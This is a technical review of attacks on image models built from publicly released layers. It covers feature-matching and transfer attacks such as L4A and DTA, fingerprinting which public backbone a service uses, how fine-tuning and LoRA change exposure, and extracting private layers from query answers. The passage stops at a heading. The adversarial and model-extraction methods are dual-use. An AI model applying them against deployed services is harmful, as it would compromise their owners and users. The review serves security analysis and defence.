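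Early layers of image networks keep most of the detail in an image. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites several studies that largely reconstructed images from these layers' outputs. The layer sizes give a rough idea of why. A standard colour image for VGG16 contains about 151,000 numbers, while the tenth layer outputs about 401,000 and the fifteenth only 4,096. The fifteenth layer is clearly too small to keep everything, but the tenth may not keep everything either, because many of its numbers are zero or redundant.

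The reported results mostly fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues attacked the face model at every layer with the same perturbation budget. Matching at layer 13 or deeper forced the chosen label at least 88.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.2% at layer 10 or shallower. On the iris model, the rate fell from at least 95.9% to below 40%. Sabour and colleagues allowed larger changes when they matched lower layers, but their matches still became closer with depth. The image they reconstructed from matched features at Caffenet's third layer was a mixture of source and target.

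Of the results in these studies, the face result comes closest to a targeted attack on a release of only the early layers. The target's first ten layers were identical to the public ones, and an attack at layer ten uses only those layers. An attacker with only the first ten of the sixteen layers would therefore have computed the same images and failed about 99% of the time.

The traffic-sign results suggest that layer ten is not always a safe place to stop. Matching features at that depth, in a network with the same layout as the face model, forced the chosen label in 43.7% of cases. Traffic signs are simpler than faces, there are fewer classes, and the attacker had a larger budget. Any of these could explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues did not separate their effects. The feature distance an attacker can reach depends on the images and the budget as well as on k.

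### Newer encoders and transformers

Recent work has repeated the attack on transformers, but with the whole encoder public. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) made invisible changes to images to match them to arbitrary targets on CLIP and on ImageBind, a model that builds on CLIP. ImageBind's unmodified classifier gave each altered image the same label as its target. They explain this with the same geometry as the two-pixel example. The encoder's final output has far fewer numbers than the image, so the image can change in many directions without affecting the output, while a small step in certain other directions changes the output a great deal.

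In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to perturb each image so that the encoder's output resembles its output for one chosen target image. Across three datasets, the perturbed images received the target's label in 67.67% to 100% of cases on a CLIP transformer and 52.53% to 99.86% on a smaller one. About a tenth of the test images probably belonged to the target class already, so an attack with no effect would still score around 10%. Wang and colleagues had forced chosen labels through a public feature extractor eight years earlier, although Lei and colleagues describe their attack as the first targeted one on pretrained encoders.

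A targeted attack seems to need a separate perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues used one perturbation for all images on a set of older-style encoders, the average success rate was between 9.13% and 76.08%, depending on the dataset, compared with over 99.9% when each image had its own. L4A can use a single perturbation because it only has to move features away from their normal values. To force a label, the attacker has to move the features of every image to roughly the same place, even though they start in different places.

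Neither of these studies tests an early transformer block. Pulfer and colleagues define a targeted version of their attack on transformer encoders but test only the untargeted one. The pattern from VGG networks may not carry over to vision transformers, because their blocks all output the same number of features. In ViT-B/32, the CLIP encoder that Lei and colleagues attacked, the first step compresses each patch from 3,072 numbers to 768. An attacker can therefore change a patch in some ways without changing its features, even at the first layer. But if the 768 numbers capture most of what people see in a patch, those changes will not be enough to hide the target image.

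Someone with only the early layers could also train their own upper layers on top of h and match features deeper in that surrogate. Evidence is mixed on whether the chosen label would carry over to the real model. When Sabour and colleagues ran their images through other ImageNet networks, 54% got a wrong label, but usually not the chosen one. Lei and colleagues had more success between small encoders with the same architecture and pretraining data. Perturbations made on one encoder produced the chosen label on the others in 56% to 81% of cases on average, with individual results from 3.61% to 99.87%. Those encoders did not share any trained weights, so a surrogate that shares its early layers with the real model might do better. For a large model, the attacker would first have to train a good replacement for everything above the split.

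## Finding out which public layers a service uses

Most of the attacks described so far work best with an exact copy of the target's public layers, so the attacker has to know which layers those are. Developers often name the base model in the model card, the description they post alongside their model. LLaVA's developers state which CLIP encoder their open vision-language model uses. If a developer keeps the choice secret, an attacker can often work it out by sending the service a few hundred images and comparing the labels it returns.

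### Comparing the answers to matched images

The two matched images from the two-pixel example, (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.7), have the same pixel sum. If candidate A's public layers output only that sum, a service built on A must give both images the same label. If candidate B's output the first pixel minus the second, the features are 0.1 and −0.5, and a service built on B might label one image "cat" and the other "dog". Different labels therefore rule out A. Matching labels are weaker evidence, since a service built on B could also produce them by chance, so the attacker needs many pairs.

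Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, used this idea against services that return only a label. For each candidate extractor, they took ordinary photographs and paired each one with a second image, which they started as plain grey and adjusted until the extractor gave it almost the same features as the photograph. The second image usually looks like noise. They then sent both images to the service and counted how often the two labels matched. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest share of matches. If that share is below 30%, or below 1.5 times the rate expected from random labels, the attacker concludes that none of the candidates is right. For a service with two classes, the share must therefore be at least 75%.

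The tests covered 126 image classifiers, built from seven public networks, six tasks and three designs for the new layers. Two of the seven networks were AlexNets trained by different organisations, so the attacker had to recognise the weights as well as the architecture. The extractors were frozen, and the attacker knew the split point. The query totals below count two images per pair for each of the seven candidates.

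| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, using photographs (%) | Correct, using random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68 | 19.84 |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24 | 50.79 |
| 50 | 700 | 100 | 62.70 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100 | 65.08 |

Services with few classes are harder to identify, because wrong candidates match more often by accident. Pairs made for VGG19 matched 4% to 13% of the time on CIFAR-100 models built on VGG16, but 66% to 86% of the time on models that only tell dogs from cats. A classifier of handwritten digits may give nearly every unfamiliar picture the same label, which makes every candidate look like a match. Chen and colleagues added a stricter rule that ignores matches on the most common label and requires at least seven matches on other labels. All 126 identifications passed this rule when the 100 pairs were made from photographs. Only 41 passed when the pairs were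 made from noise, but all 41 were correct.

The original rule is less reliable when the true extractor is not among the candidates. The attacker did not have GoogLeNet, and the method wrongly attributed five of the 18 models built on it to one of the seven candidates. It did the same with five of 36 models trained from scratch.

### Why early layers are harder to recognise

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues built their classifiers on shallower parts of the public networks, and the attacker also had to work out the split point. They divided each network into blocks at its pooling layers, which shrink the grid of features. The attacker still got all 126 identifications right when the classifiers left out the last block, but only 83 (65.87%) when they left out the last two.

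The likely reason is that early layers keep so much detail that a matched image has to be nearly a copy of the original. Any service gives two identical images the same label, so such a pair can't be used to tell which layers a service uses. The images that Chen and colleagues matched at early blocks kept visible parts of the original photograph, so services built on other networks also tended to give them the same label as the original. Early features are also more similar across networks.

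A release of only the first few layers would be even shallower, so this method would probably recognise it less often. This gives only limited protection, because an attacker who just wants to cause errors can skip the identification, compute an L4A perturbation from each candidate's first layer and see which one changes the service's answers.

### Looking for a candidate that stands out

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, replaced the fixed threshold with a statistical test. They took ten photographs and made five matched images for each one on every candidate encoder. A candidate's score ζ is the share of its 50 matched images that get the same label from the service as the original photograph. The test measures how far each score lies above the average:

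zᵢ = (ζᵢ − mean of all scores) / (standard deviation of all scores)

If exactly one candidate has a z above 1.7, the attacker names that one. Otherwise the attacker gives no answer. With six candidates, this takes about 310 queries to the service.

The test identified the right encoder for 16 of 18 image classifiers with frozen encoders. It was inconclusive for the other two, both on the house-number task SVHN. Fu and colleagues varied the number of new layers on top from one to four in two cases, and it made little difference.

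A high z-score can come from weak evidence. With N candidates, z cannot exceed (N − 1)/√N, which is 2.04 for six. A candidate reaches this maximum whenever the others all tie below it, however small its lead. On a food classifier built on a CLIP encoder, the right candidate got the maximum score by matching on one image out of 50, while the other five matched on none. With four candidates or fewer, z can never reach the threshold of 1.7, so the test can't identify any candidate.

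This also means the test can pick a wrong encoder when the true one is missing from the list. When Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from each of the six CIFAR-10 cases, the test picked a wrong one in one case, although their introduction claims that the attack never does this. The published scores for that case show that the wrong encoder matched on one image and the other four encoders on none. Applying the same rule to the published scores for the other two tasks gives one more wrong answer in twelve cases. The error rate is low, but also requiring a minimum number of matches would make the rule safer.

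Fu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the candidate encoders only through paid services, and so had to estimate gradients from their outputs. This takes a million queries per encoder, at an estimated cost of up to $100. Someone who has downloaded the public layers can compute the gradients directly, without paying for queries.

The test was also tried on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which writes text instead of choosing a label. The model rated the similarity of each photograph and a matched image from 0 to 1, and this rating was used as the score. Among seven candidates, the true encoder scored 0.73 (z = 1.88) and the runner-up 0.66. With the true encoder removed, the highest z was 1.52, so the test correctly identified no encoder. This is a single result on a model whose encoder was already public, but it shows that an attacker can test a service that gives free-form answers, provided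 the service accepts two images at once.

### Response times and confidence scores

Some services return class probabilities as well as a label. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) first timed a service's responses to shortlist possible architectures, because networks of different designs take different amounts of time to process an image. The shortlist contained the right architecture for 98.5% of the models they tested. They then sent about five adversarial images, chosen because the shortlisted architectures misclassify them in different ways, and compared the service's five most likely classes and their probabilities with those of models they had trained themselves.

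Across 27 architectures, Shukla and colleagues identified the target model's architecture correctly 88.8% of the time on average with fewer than 20 queries, even though every layer of the target models had been open to fine-tuning. However, the attacker needs data similar to the target's training set and must train several models of every architecture for comparison. The method also cannot distinguish between two sets of weights for the same architecture, which an attacker must do to pick the right public layers.

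Timing would help less if only the early layers were released, because the total time also depends on the private layers, and the attacker does not know how many there are. Shukla and colleagues timed the reference models and the targets on the same system, but a real attacker would also have to account for the service's hardware.

Researchers at Baidu used confidence scores to identify the networks inside object detectors, which locate and label the things in a picture. The summary of their Black Hat Asia talk, *The Cost of Learning from the Best* (2019), cites a survey finding that most mainstream detectors used prize-winning ImageNet classifiers as their first few layers. However, the candidates in the slides use nearly the whole feature extractor from networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

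In the slides, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe altering an image until the features at one of a candidate's last few layers are nearly all equal. Recognisable images make some features much stronger than others, so evening them out removes most of what the later layers rely on. The attacker makes such an image for each candidate and sends them all to the detector. In one illustration, the confidence that a picture contains a cat falls from 0.89 to 0.41. The candidate whose image causes the largest fall is probably the one inside the detector. Neither the summary nor the slides give the number of detectors surveyed or the share of identifications that were correct, so the talk is stronger evidence that detectors shared extractors in 2019 than that attackers could reliably identify which extractor a detector used.

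### What makes identification harder

Many public networks now exist in several nearly identical versions, which are difficult to tell apart. Chen and colleagues tested three pairs, each consisting of a clean network and a copy they had fine-tuned to contain a backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces a chosen answer). They identified the right network for 19 of the 27 classifiers built on a backdoored version and 15 of the 27 built on a clean one. Guessing at random within the correct pair would give 13 or 14 right answers in each group. This confusion may not matter to an attacker, because two networks with almost the same weights produce almost the same features, and a perturbation made using one will probably work on the other. It matters much more to someone who wants to warn the users of a backdoored network.

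Fine-tuning the extractor also weakens the signal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy generally fell as the developer retrained more blocks. The right candidate's lead shrank most in ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using running averages that change with the new training data. Fu and colleagues tested only classifiers with frozen encoders, so their result of 16 out of 18 is weak evidence about services that have retrained the encoder.

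Returning only a label stops the Baidu method and the one by Shukla and colleagues, as described. It also stops an older test by Wang and colleagues, which sends an image whose features are nearly all zero and looks at the confidence values. It doesn't stop the two methods that compare matched images. Query limits also offer little protection, since 140 queries were enough for 95% accuracy with seven candidates. A longer list of candidates would need proportionally more queries.

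### Testing model lineage for legitimate reasons

Model owners can use the same signals to check whether someone has built on their work without permission, or to find every system that has inherited a known flaw. Recent work mostly concerns language models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent and count how often their next tokens match. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they compare the suspect with a set of control models too. They conclude that the suspect derives from the parent only if its agreement with the parent is significantly higher than with every control.

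For example, suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. This gap is about 1.4 standard errors over 100 prompts, which could easily be chance, but about 4.5 over 1,000 prompts, which is very unlikely to be chance. Nikolić and colleagues also correct for the number of controls, since each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. More prompts cannot fix badly chosen controls. If the parent writes code and the controls do not, an unrelated coding model may seem to be derived from the parent.

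*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also includes among a model's descendants copies compressed by storing the weights less precisely. It covers services that return token probabilities and services that return only text.

The most recent test, from *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently and confidently gets wrong and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original on 39, and an unrelated model agreed on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, an owner who checks 1,000 unrelated services should expect to wrongly flag about ten.

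Both tests assume that the suspect's developer is not trying to evade them. They also compare the answers of complete models, so someone who has only the early layers cannot run them. The developer who released those layers has the complete model, but a service with newly trained private layers may no longer give the same answers as the original.

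## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves exposed

An attacker may know which public layers a service started from, but the service may have changed them since. If the developer trained only the later layers, g, then the public layers, h, are unchanged, and an attack shifts their features exactly as the attacker computed. Retraining g can only change how g responds to that shift.

A developer who also trains the early layers gets a different version of them, h′. The attacker still has only h, so an attack designed using h must also work on h′.

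### How much of an attack survives

Suppose fine-tuning moves the features of any image, clean or attacked, by at most η:

‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ η

Let A be the distance by which a perturbation δ moves an image's features in the public layers. At worst, fine-tuning moves the clean and the attacked features towards each other by η each, so in the service

‖h′(x + δ) − h′(x)‖ ≥ A − 2η

If A is 10 and η is 2, a disturbance of at least 6 remains. For feature matching, let e be the distance that remains between the attacker's image x′ and the target image t. Here the worst case is that fine-tuning moves the two apart:

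‖h′(x′) − h′(t)‖ ≤ e + 2η

If e is 0.5 and η is again 2, the mismatch can grow to 4.5, nine times its original size, while the same drift removes at most 40% of the disturbance. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken attacks that force a chosen answer more than attacks that only cause errors.

Both bounds are pessimistic, because the drift in two similar images' features partly cancels out. If fine-tuning adds 2 to one feature of every image, η is 2 but the distances between images stay the same. The drift cancels only partly if fine-tuning changes the weights of the earlier four-pixel filter from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.9, −1, 1, −0.9). The response to the clean image falls from 0.1 to 0.09 and the response to the attacked one from 0.3 to 0.28, so η is 0.02. The bound guarantees a shift of at least 0.16, but the actual shift is 0.19, only 5% less than the original 0.2.

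Neither bound guarantees a wrong answer, because the output also depends on how g, which the developer has also retrained, responds to the shifted features. The attacker usually doesn't know η. A developer could measure drift on ordinary images, but attacked images are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and their features may drift by a different amount. If η is 5 or more in the example, the first bound guarantees nothing, although the attack may still work.

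Drift also tends to build up with depth. The first layer receives the same image as before, but the second applies changed weights to features that have already changed. So η usually grows with k even if fine-tuning changes every layer equally.

### How far the early layers move

Fine-tuning usually changes some layers more than others. Ban and Dong compared weights before and after fine-tuning in two ResNets and a vision transformer, and found that later layers changed more. They measured each layer's change by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. They rescaled the norm to run from 0 to 1, so their graphs show which layers changed most but not by how much. The norm also depends on layer size. If every weight changes by the same amount, a layer with 100 times as many weights has a norm ten times as large, and a ResNet's later layers are much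 bigger than its early ones. The transformer result is more convincing because its blocks are all the same size.

Dividing the change by the norm of the original weights avoids this problem. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) does this for a transformer trained on orbital trajectories. The first five blocks changed by less than 2%, while the next six changed by more than 10%. For comparison, the filter in the example changed by about 7%.

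Recent studies of language models mostly find that fine-tuning changes later layers more than early ones. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), weight changes grew towards the upper layers, and the number of dimensions that the features occupy hardly changed in the lower half of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the layers whose weights changed more had features less similar to the originals (a correlation of −0.79). *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in features in roughly the last tenth of the layers, and more change in smaller models than in larger ones.

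Full fine-tuning rarely leaves a layer exactly as it was, even when the changes are small. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of the parameters differed from the original in every fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B it examined.

The first layer of a language model can be an exception to the trend. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found that the input word vectors were among the parts that changed most when a model was adapted to Tibetan, along with the output layer and some middle and late layers. That comparison uses raw norms, which are likely to be high for a large table of word vectors, but a language that was rare in pretraining would plausibly change those vectors. *Elytra* (2025) also cites an earlier study in which the input and output layers dominated the weight changes. A downstream developer who works in a new language may therefore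 change the public layers more than the block-by-block trend suggests.

All of these models also had pretrained upper layers when fine-tuning began. A developer who builds on released early layers must add untrained upper layers, which at first send large and fairly random gradients back to h. The early layers may then drift further than in these studies, unless the developer freezes them until the new layers have settled.

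### Low-rank adapters

Many developers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction, W′ = W + UV, where U and V are much thinner matrices. If W is 768 by 768 and the correction has rank 8, the developer trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. V compresses the 768 inputs to 8 numbers, so the correction responds to only 8 of the 768 independent directions in which the input can vary. A change an attacker makes in the other 760 directions has the same effect on this matrix's output as it did before fine-tuning.

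Pulfer and colleagues added rank-8 adapters to the attention layers of three vision encoders and trained the adapters on ImageNet. Attacks computed on the original encoders still worked on the adapted ones, but were much less effective after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also changes the MLP modules, which process each token separately and which these adapters left alone. In Llama models, the MLP modules changed more than the attention modules, according to *Weight Patching* (2026).

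However, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training a selected subset of adapter weights changed a language model's predictions, while training a random subset barely changed them, even though the weights moved about as far in both cases. Most of the selected weights were in the early layers, but the effect on predictions was largest in the later ones. A small weight change in the public layers is therefore only weak evidence that η is small, especially when k is large.

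### The Downstream Transfer Attack

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison of tuning methods. It tests attacks on vision transformers after full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules to each block and leaves the original weights fixed.

Their attack (DTA) makes a separate perturbation for each image, with no pixel changed by more than 10/255. It tries to turn the features of every patch in a new direction, and measures success by the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked patches, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack works in three stages:

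1. Attack the first block. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, stop.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack blocks 4 to 12 together, then find the four blocks where the similarity fell furthest.
3. Start once more and attack only those four.

Zheng and colleagues used three versions of the same 12-block network, each pretrained differently. MAE fills in hidden parts of images, DINO learns without labels by comparing views of an image, and AugReg learns from labels. They tested each version on Ban and Dong's ten tasks and included L4A for comparison. Their success rates include clean errors, as in the original L4A experiments. The table gives averages over the ten tasks in whole percentages, with clean error calculated from the published accuracies.

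| Pretraining | Tuning | Clean error (%) | Error under L4A (%) | Error under DTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Full | 18 | 95 | 95 |
| MAE | LoRA | 14 | 95 | 96 |
| MAE | AdaptFormer | 15 | 95 | 95 |
| DINO | Full | 12 | 23 | 88 |
| DINO | LoRA | 13 | 49 | 94 |
| DINO | AdaptFormer | 15 | 57 | 96 |
| AugReg | Full | 13 | 34 | 96 |
| AugReg | LoRA | 16 | 46 | 96 |
| AugReg | AdaptFormer | 18 | 48 | 95 |

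The overall average error rate under DTA is 93.11% after full fine-tuning, 95.22% after LoRA and 95.32% after AdaptFormer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave models more exposed. The difference is very small for DTA, which adds about 79, 81 and 79 percentage points to the error rate on clean images. An attack this strong causes errors on nearly every image, so the results can't differ much between tuning methods. The tuning method matters more for L4A, which adds about 37 points after full fine-tuning and about 50 after either of the others.

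Pretraining matters even more. L4A reaches 95% on MAE, the only kind of transformer Ban and Dong tested in their main experiments, but adds only 11 points of error on the fully fine-tuned DINO models. The 95% result therefore probably reflects MAE more than transformers in general.

The best block to attack also depended on pretraining. It was one of the first three for MAE, one of blocks 7 to 9 for DINO, and block 11 or 12 for AugReg. Someone with only the first three blocks could probably repeat most of the attack on the MAE models but could not run the later blocks that attacks on DINO and AugReg seem to require.

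Zheng and colleagues also ran the same images through the pretrained and fine-tuned networks and measured the cosine similarity between their features at block 8. The features were more similar for attacked images than for clean ones. This suggests that η is smaller on attacked images than a developer would estimate from clean ones, although cosine similarity ignores changes in vector length. Features also stayed closer to the originals after LoRA and AdaptFormer than after full fine-tuning.

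The attacks also worked on tasks other than classification. On a model built on MAE that divides images into labelled regions, L4A reduced the score for overlap with the correct regions from 48.13 to 17.45, and DTA reduced it to 15.54. Larger networks seemed to resist better. Across four tasks, fully fine-tuned AugReg models under DTA had an average error of 93.07% for the small version and 75.25% for the large one. However, the table comparing sizes has at least one mistake, because its L4A figures for the middle size repeat those for DINO in the main results. Zheng and colleagues also tuned each attack's settings and reported the best result, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

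### How much a complete backbone is worth

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran many more tests on complete public feature extractors, or backbones. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 backbones, mostly AlexNets and ResNets, on four datasets. They used four tuning methods, adding either one or three new layers to a backbone and then training either the whole network or only the new layers.

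The "backbone attack" changes an image until the backbone's output points in a different direction, without using knowledge of the target's task or new layers. In the reported experiments, it caused more errors than a black-box attack and almost all attacks through surrogate models, whatever the tuning method. It was often nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the target itself.

The comparison with the black-box attack is weaker than it sounds because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed that attack only ten queries per image, although they note that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. A black-box attack with a normal query budget might well do better than the backbone attack. The comparison with the white-box attack is more informative because it shows how little the attacker loses by not knowing the private layers.

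Arakelyan and colleagues tested surrogate attacks while varying how closely the surrogate's training resembled the target's. The attacks became less effective mainly when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had fine-tuned the whole network, and next when the attacker didn't know the dataset. Not knowing the number of new layers mattered least. The attacks worked well on targets with frozen backbones but much less well on fully fine-tuned ones.

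The bound suggests why attacking the backbone directly can work better than training a surrogate. If fine-tuning moves features by at most η, the target's features are within η of the backbone's, but they can be up to 2η from those of a surrogate that the attacker fine-tunes separately. When η is 2, an attack that shifts the backbone's features by 10 is guaranteed to shift the target's by at least 6, compared with at least 2 for an attack that shifts the surrogate's features by 10.

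Arakelyan and colleagues also list average transfer rates for each backbone. For a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR, these are 51.57% on CIFAR-10, 65.91% on CIFAR-100, 30.26% on flowers and 44.12% on pets. Some of the rates are hard to interpret because they include clean errors. On CIFAR-10, the five backbones pretrained to colour black-and-white photographs have rates between 87.84% and 89.86%, about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The attacks may have worked extremely well on these classifiers, or the classifiers may never have learned the task.

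In a further experiment, Arakelyan and colleagues compared the backbone attack with attacks using surrogates that matched the target's training in every respect except batch size, the number of images per training step. The results show that someone who already has the backbone gains little by training a surrogate on top of it. They don't establish the intended claim, that the backbone's weights are at least as useful to an attacker as everything else about how the target was trained, because the surrogates started from the same backbone as the targets and their attacks also benefited from its weights.

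### Models inside Android apps

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. They state that earlier feature-matching attacks, including the one by Wang and colleagues, work only if the developer has left all the pretrained weights unchanged, but they did not test those attacks. They tested an older attack that perturbs an image using the pretrained model's own classes. It fooled classifiers in only 4% to 34% of cases even when the base layers were completely frozen, so its poor results are not evidence about the effect of changing the pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in attacks of this kind.

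Huang and Chen compute the perturbation on a surrogate model because the file format of the app's model prevents them from computing gradients on it directly. To build the surrogate, they extract the model file from the app, compare it with public models to find its origin, and check which layers still have identical weights. They then take the same public model, freeze the matching layers, and train it to distinguish the class they want to attack from one other class.

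This attack succeeded 36% of the time on a flower classifier built from MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, when the developer had frozen the whole base. It succeeded 50% to 58% of the time when the developer had retrained the base's last 10 to 60 layers. Each figure comes from 50 images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The increase could be chance, but there is no sign that retraining made the attack less successful. However, even with 60 layers retrained, the first 94 of the base's 154 layers, as the software counts them, were still identical to the public ones.

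Huang and Chen's attack fooled a real skin cancer recognition app on 47 of 50 images, even though its developer had retrained every layer of the MobileNet it used. In their comparison, the older attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Overall, they fooled 38 (72%) of the 53 apps they found that used fine-tuned public models. They counted an app as fooled if they could make adversarial images that deceived it without a person noticing, so the 72% is a share of apps, not of images.

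### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's goal. Forcing a chosen label requires a close feature match, which drift during fine-tuning can easily spoil. On Wang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned flower model, feature matching almost never forced the chosen label but could still cause some error in more than a third of cases. Huang and Chen's claim about earlier attacks fits the first result but not the second. The claim also fails when fine-tuning is brief, as with the PyTorch tutorial model, where matching still usually forced the chosen label.

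Depth explains some of the remaining differences. L4A needs only the first block, which usually changes least, and it caused about 95% error on the MAE models under all three tuning methods. The attacks that Pulfer and colleagues found much weaker after full fine-tuning target an encoder's final features, which probably change most. But depth can't explain everything, because DTA attacked middle and late blocks and still caused 88% to 96% error after full fine-tuning. One possible reason for this difference is that Pulfer and colleagues' encoders may have changed more, since they were fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, far more than most of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues used. DTA also chooses the blocks where it has the largest effect on each image, so it starts with a larger A.

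Further fine-tuning can leave a model more exposed. Ban and Dong tracked a model as it learned to classify STL-10 images. After 5 rounds of training, it was 95.38% accurate on clean images and 55.02% accurate under their attack. By round 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. The early layers had presumably moved further from the public ones by then, but the later layers had also changed and apparently become more sensitive to the disturbance the attack still caused. Developers therefore can't rely on ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't designed as a defence, to remove the exposure.

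It is still unclear how often attacks built on an open base language model also work on models fine-tuned from it. In *Snare* (2026), such attacks failed against versions with LoRA adapters, but those adapters appear to be part of a defence rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

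## Copying the layers that were kept private

An attacker can also try to copy the private layers, g. Because h is public, the attacker can compute the features h(x) of some images, then send the same images to the service and record its answers. Each pair of features and answer is an input and output of g, so the attacker can train a replacement, ĝ, on these pairs. The copy of the full model is ĝ(h(x)).

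### Solving for a single private layer

If g is a single layer and the service returns probabilities, the attacker may not need to train anything. A single layer gives class i the score wᵢ·z + bᵢ, where z = h(x), and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities undoes the softmax:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The service supplies the left side and the public layers supply z, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. With d features, each pair of classes has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 sufficiently different images are enough to solve for them.

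Suppose h outputs two features and the service reports the probability that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog. Three pictures have the features (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the service gives cat probabilities of 81.8%, 98.9% and 37.8%. The logs of the cat-to-dog probability ratios are 1.5, 4.5 and −0.5. Raising the first feature by 1 adds 3, and raising the second by 1 subtracts 2, so the weights are 3 and −2 and the constant is 0.5. If the service rounds to whole percentages, the attacker gets 3.08, −2.01 and 0.44, which are close to the exact values. If it returns only labels, the attacker learns "cat, cat, dog", which fits countless other weights. Copying is still possible, but it takes more queries and gives only an approximation.

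A ResNet50 has 2,048 final features, so 2,049 queries would be enough in principle to copy a linear last layer. For 101 classes, that layer has about 207,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in the whole network. Public layers help an attacker most when the private part, g, is small and the target uses the public part, h, exactly as published.

The attacker's advantage shrinks quickly as the split point moves towards the input. The first ten of VGG16's sixteen layers hold only about 6% of its weights, so an attacker who knows them still has to replace the other 94%. The algebraic method also fails, because several layers together are not linear. If the developer has fine-tuned h, the attacker's value of z is also slightly wrong.

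A copy only has to behave like the original, so some of its weights can be wrong. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a copy of VGG-11 matched the original's accuracy although many weights in one late layer were wrong. Some of that layer's inputs were always zero, so the weights attached to them had no effect on the model's output and the attack could not recover them.

### The feature-space shortcut

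Gecko, the private-inference system by Wei and colleagues, is the most thorough test of combining a public encoder with a private predictor. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The method is slow, so Gecko has the user run a public encoder unencrypted and encrypts only the features. Processing a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 0.99 seconds, compared with 145 to 188 seconds for systems that protect an entire ResNet50.

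Wei and colleagues worried that releasing the early layers might make the model easier to copy. Deep features leave out much of the image, so learning to map them to answers may be easier than learning to map whole images to answers. The researchers call this the feature-space shortcut.

For example, if an image has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), there are four possible images, and a service could sort them into two classes in 16 ways. An attacker who treats the service as a black box needs four queries to find out which way it uses. If the service's only feature is the sum of the pixels, that feature has three possible values (0, 1 and 2), which leaves eight possible services. An attacker who knows this needs only three queries.

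Gecko's design follows two information-theoretic criteria. H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X, and I(X; X̃) is how much the features X̃ reduce that uncertainty.

- **Prediction-artifact independence** requires I(Ỹ; P | X̃) = 0, where P is the public part and Ỹ is the private predictor's output. Once someone knows the features, the public part must reveal nothing more about the output. A frozen general-purpose encoder should meet this condition, but one fine-tuned on the private data would not.
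- **Information preservation** requires that the features lose nothing about the input, so that ℓ_X = 1 − I(X; X̃)/H(X) = 0, and that the private output likewise loses nothing about the final answer. If the four two-pixel images are equally likely, H(X) is 2 bits and the sum carries 1.5 bits, so ℓ_X is 0.25.

Wei and colleagues prove that when both criteria and some further conditions hold, publishing the encoder leaves an outsider as uncertain about the service's behaviour as before. But one of the conditions is the assumption that lossless features leave the private function as uncertain as the original one, which is a large part of what needed proving. The result also concerns uncertainty before the attacker has sent any queries, while extraction depends on how quickly queries reduce that uncertainty. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not directly show how hard a model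 is to copy.

The criteria are still useful for early layers. These layers keep most of the image, so they come fairly close to information preservation without special design. Whether they meet the first criterion depends on whose private layers the attacker wants. If a hospital trains new layers on top of h to sort X-rays, h contains nothing from the hospital's data. But the original developer's later layers came from the same training run as h, so they are not independent of it.

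### How much Gecko's public parts helped

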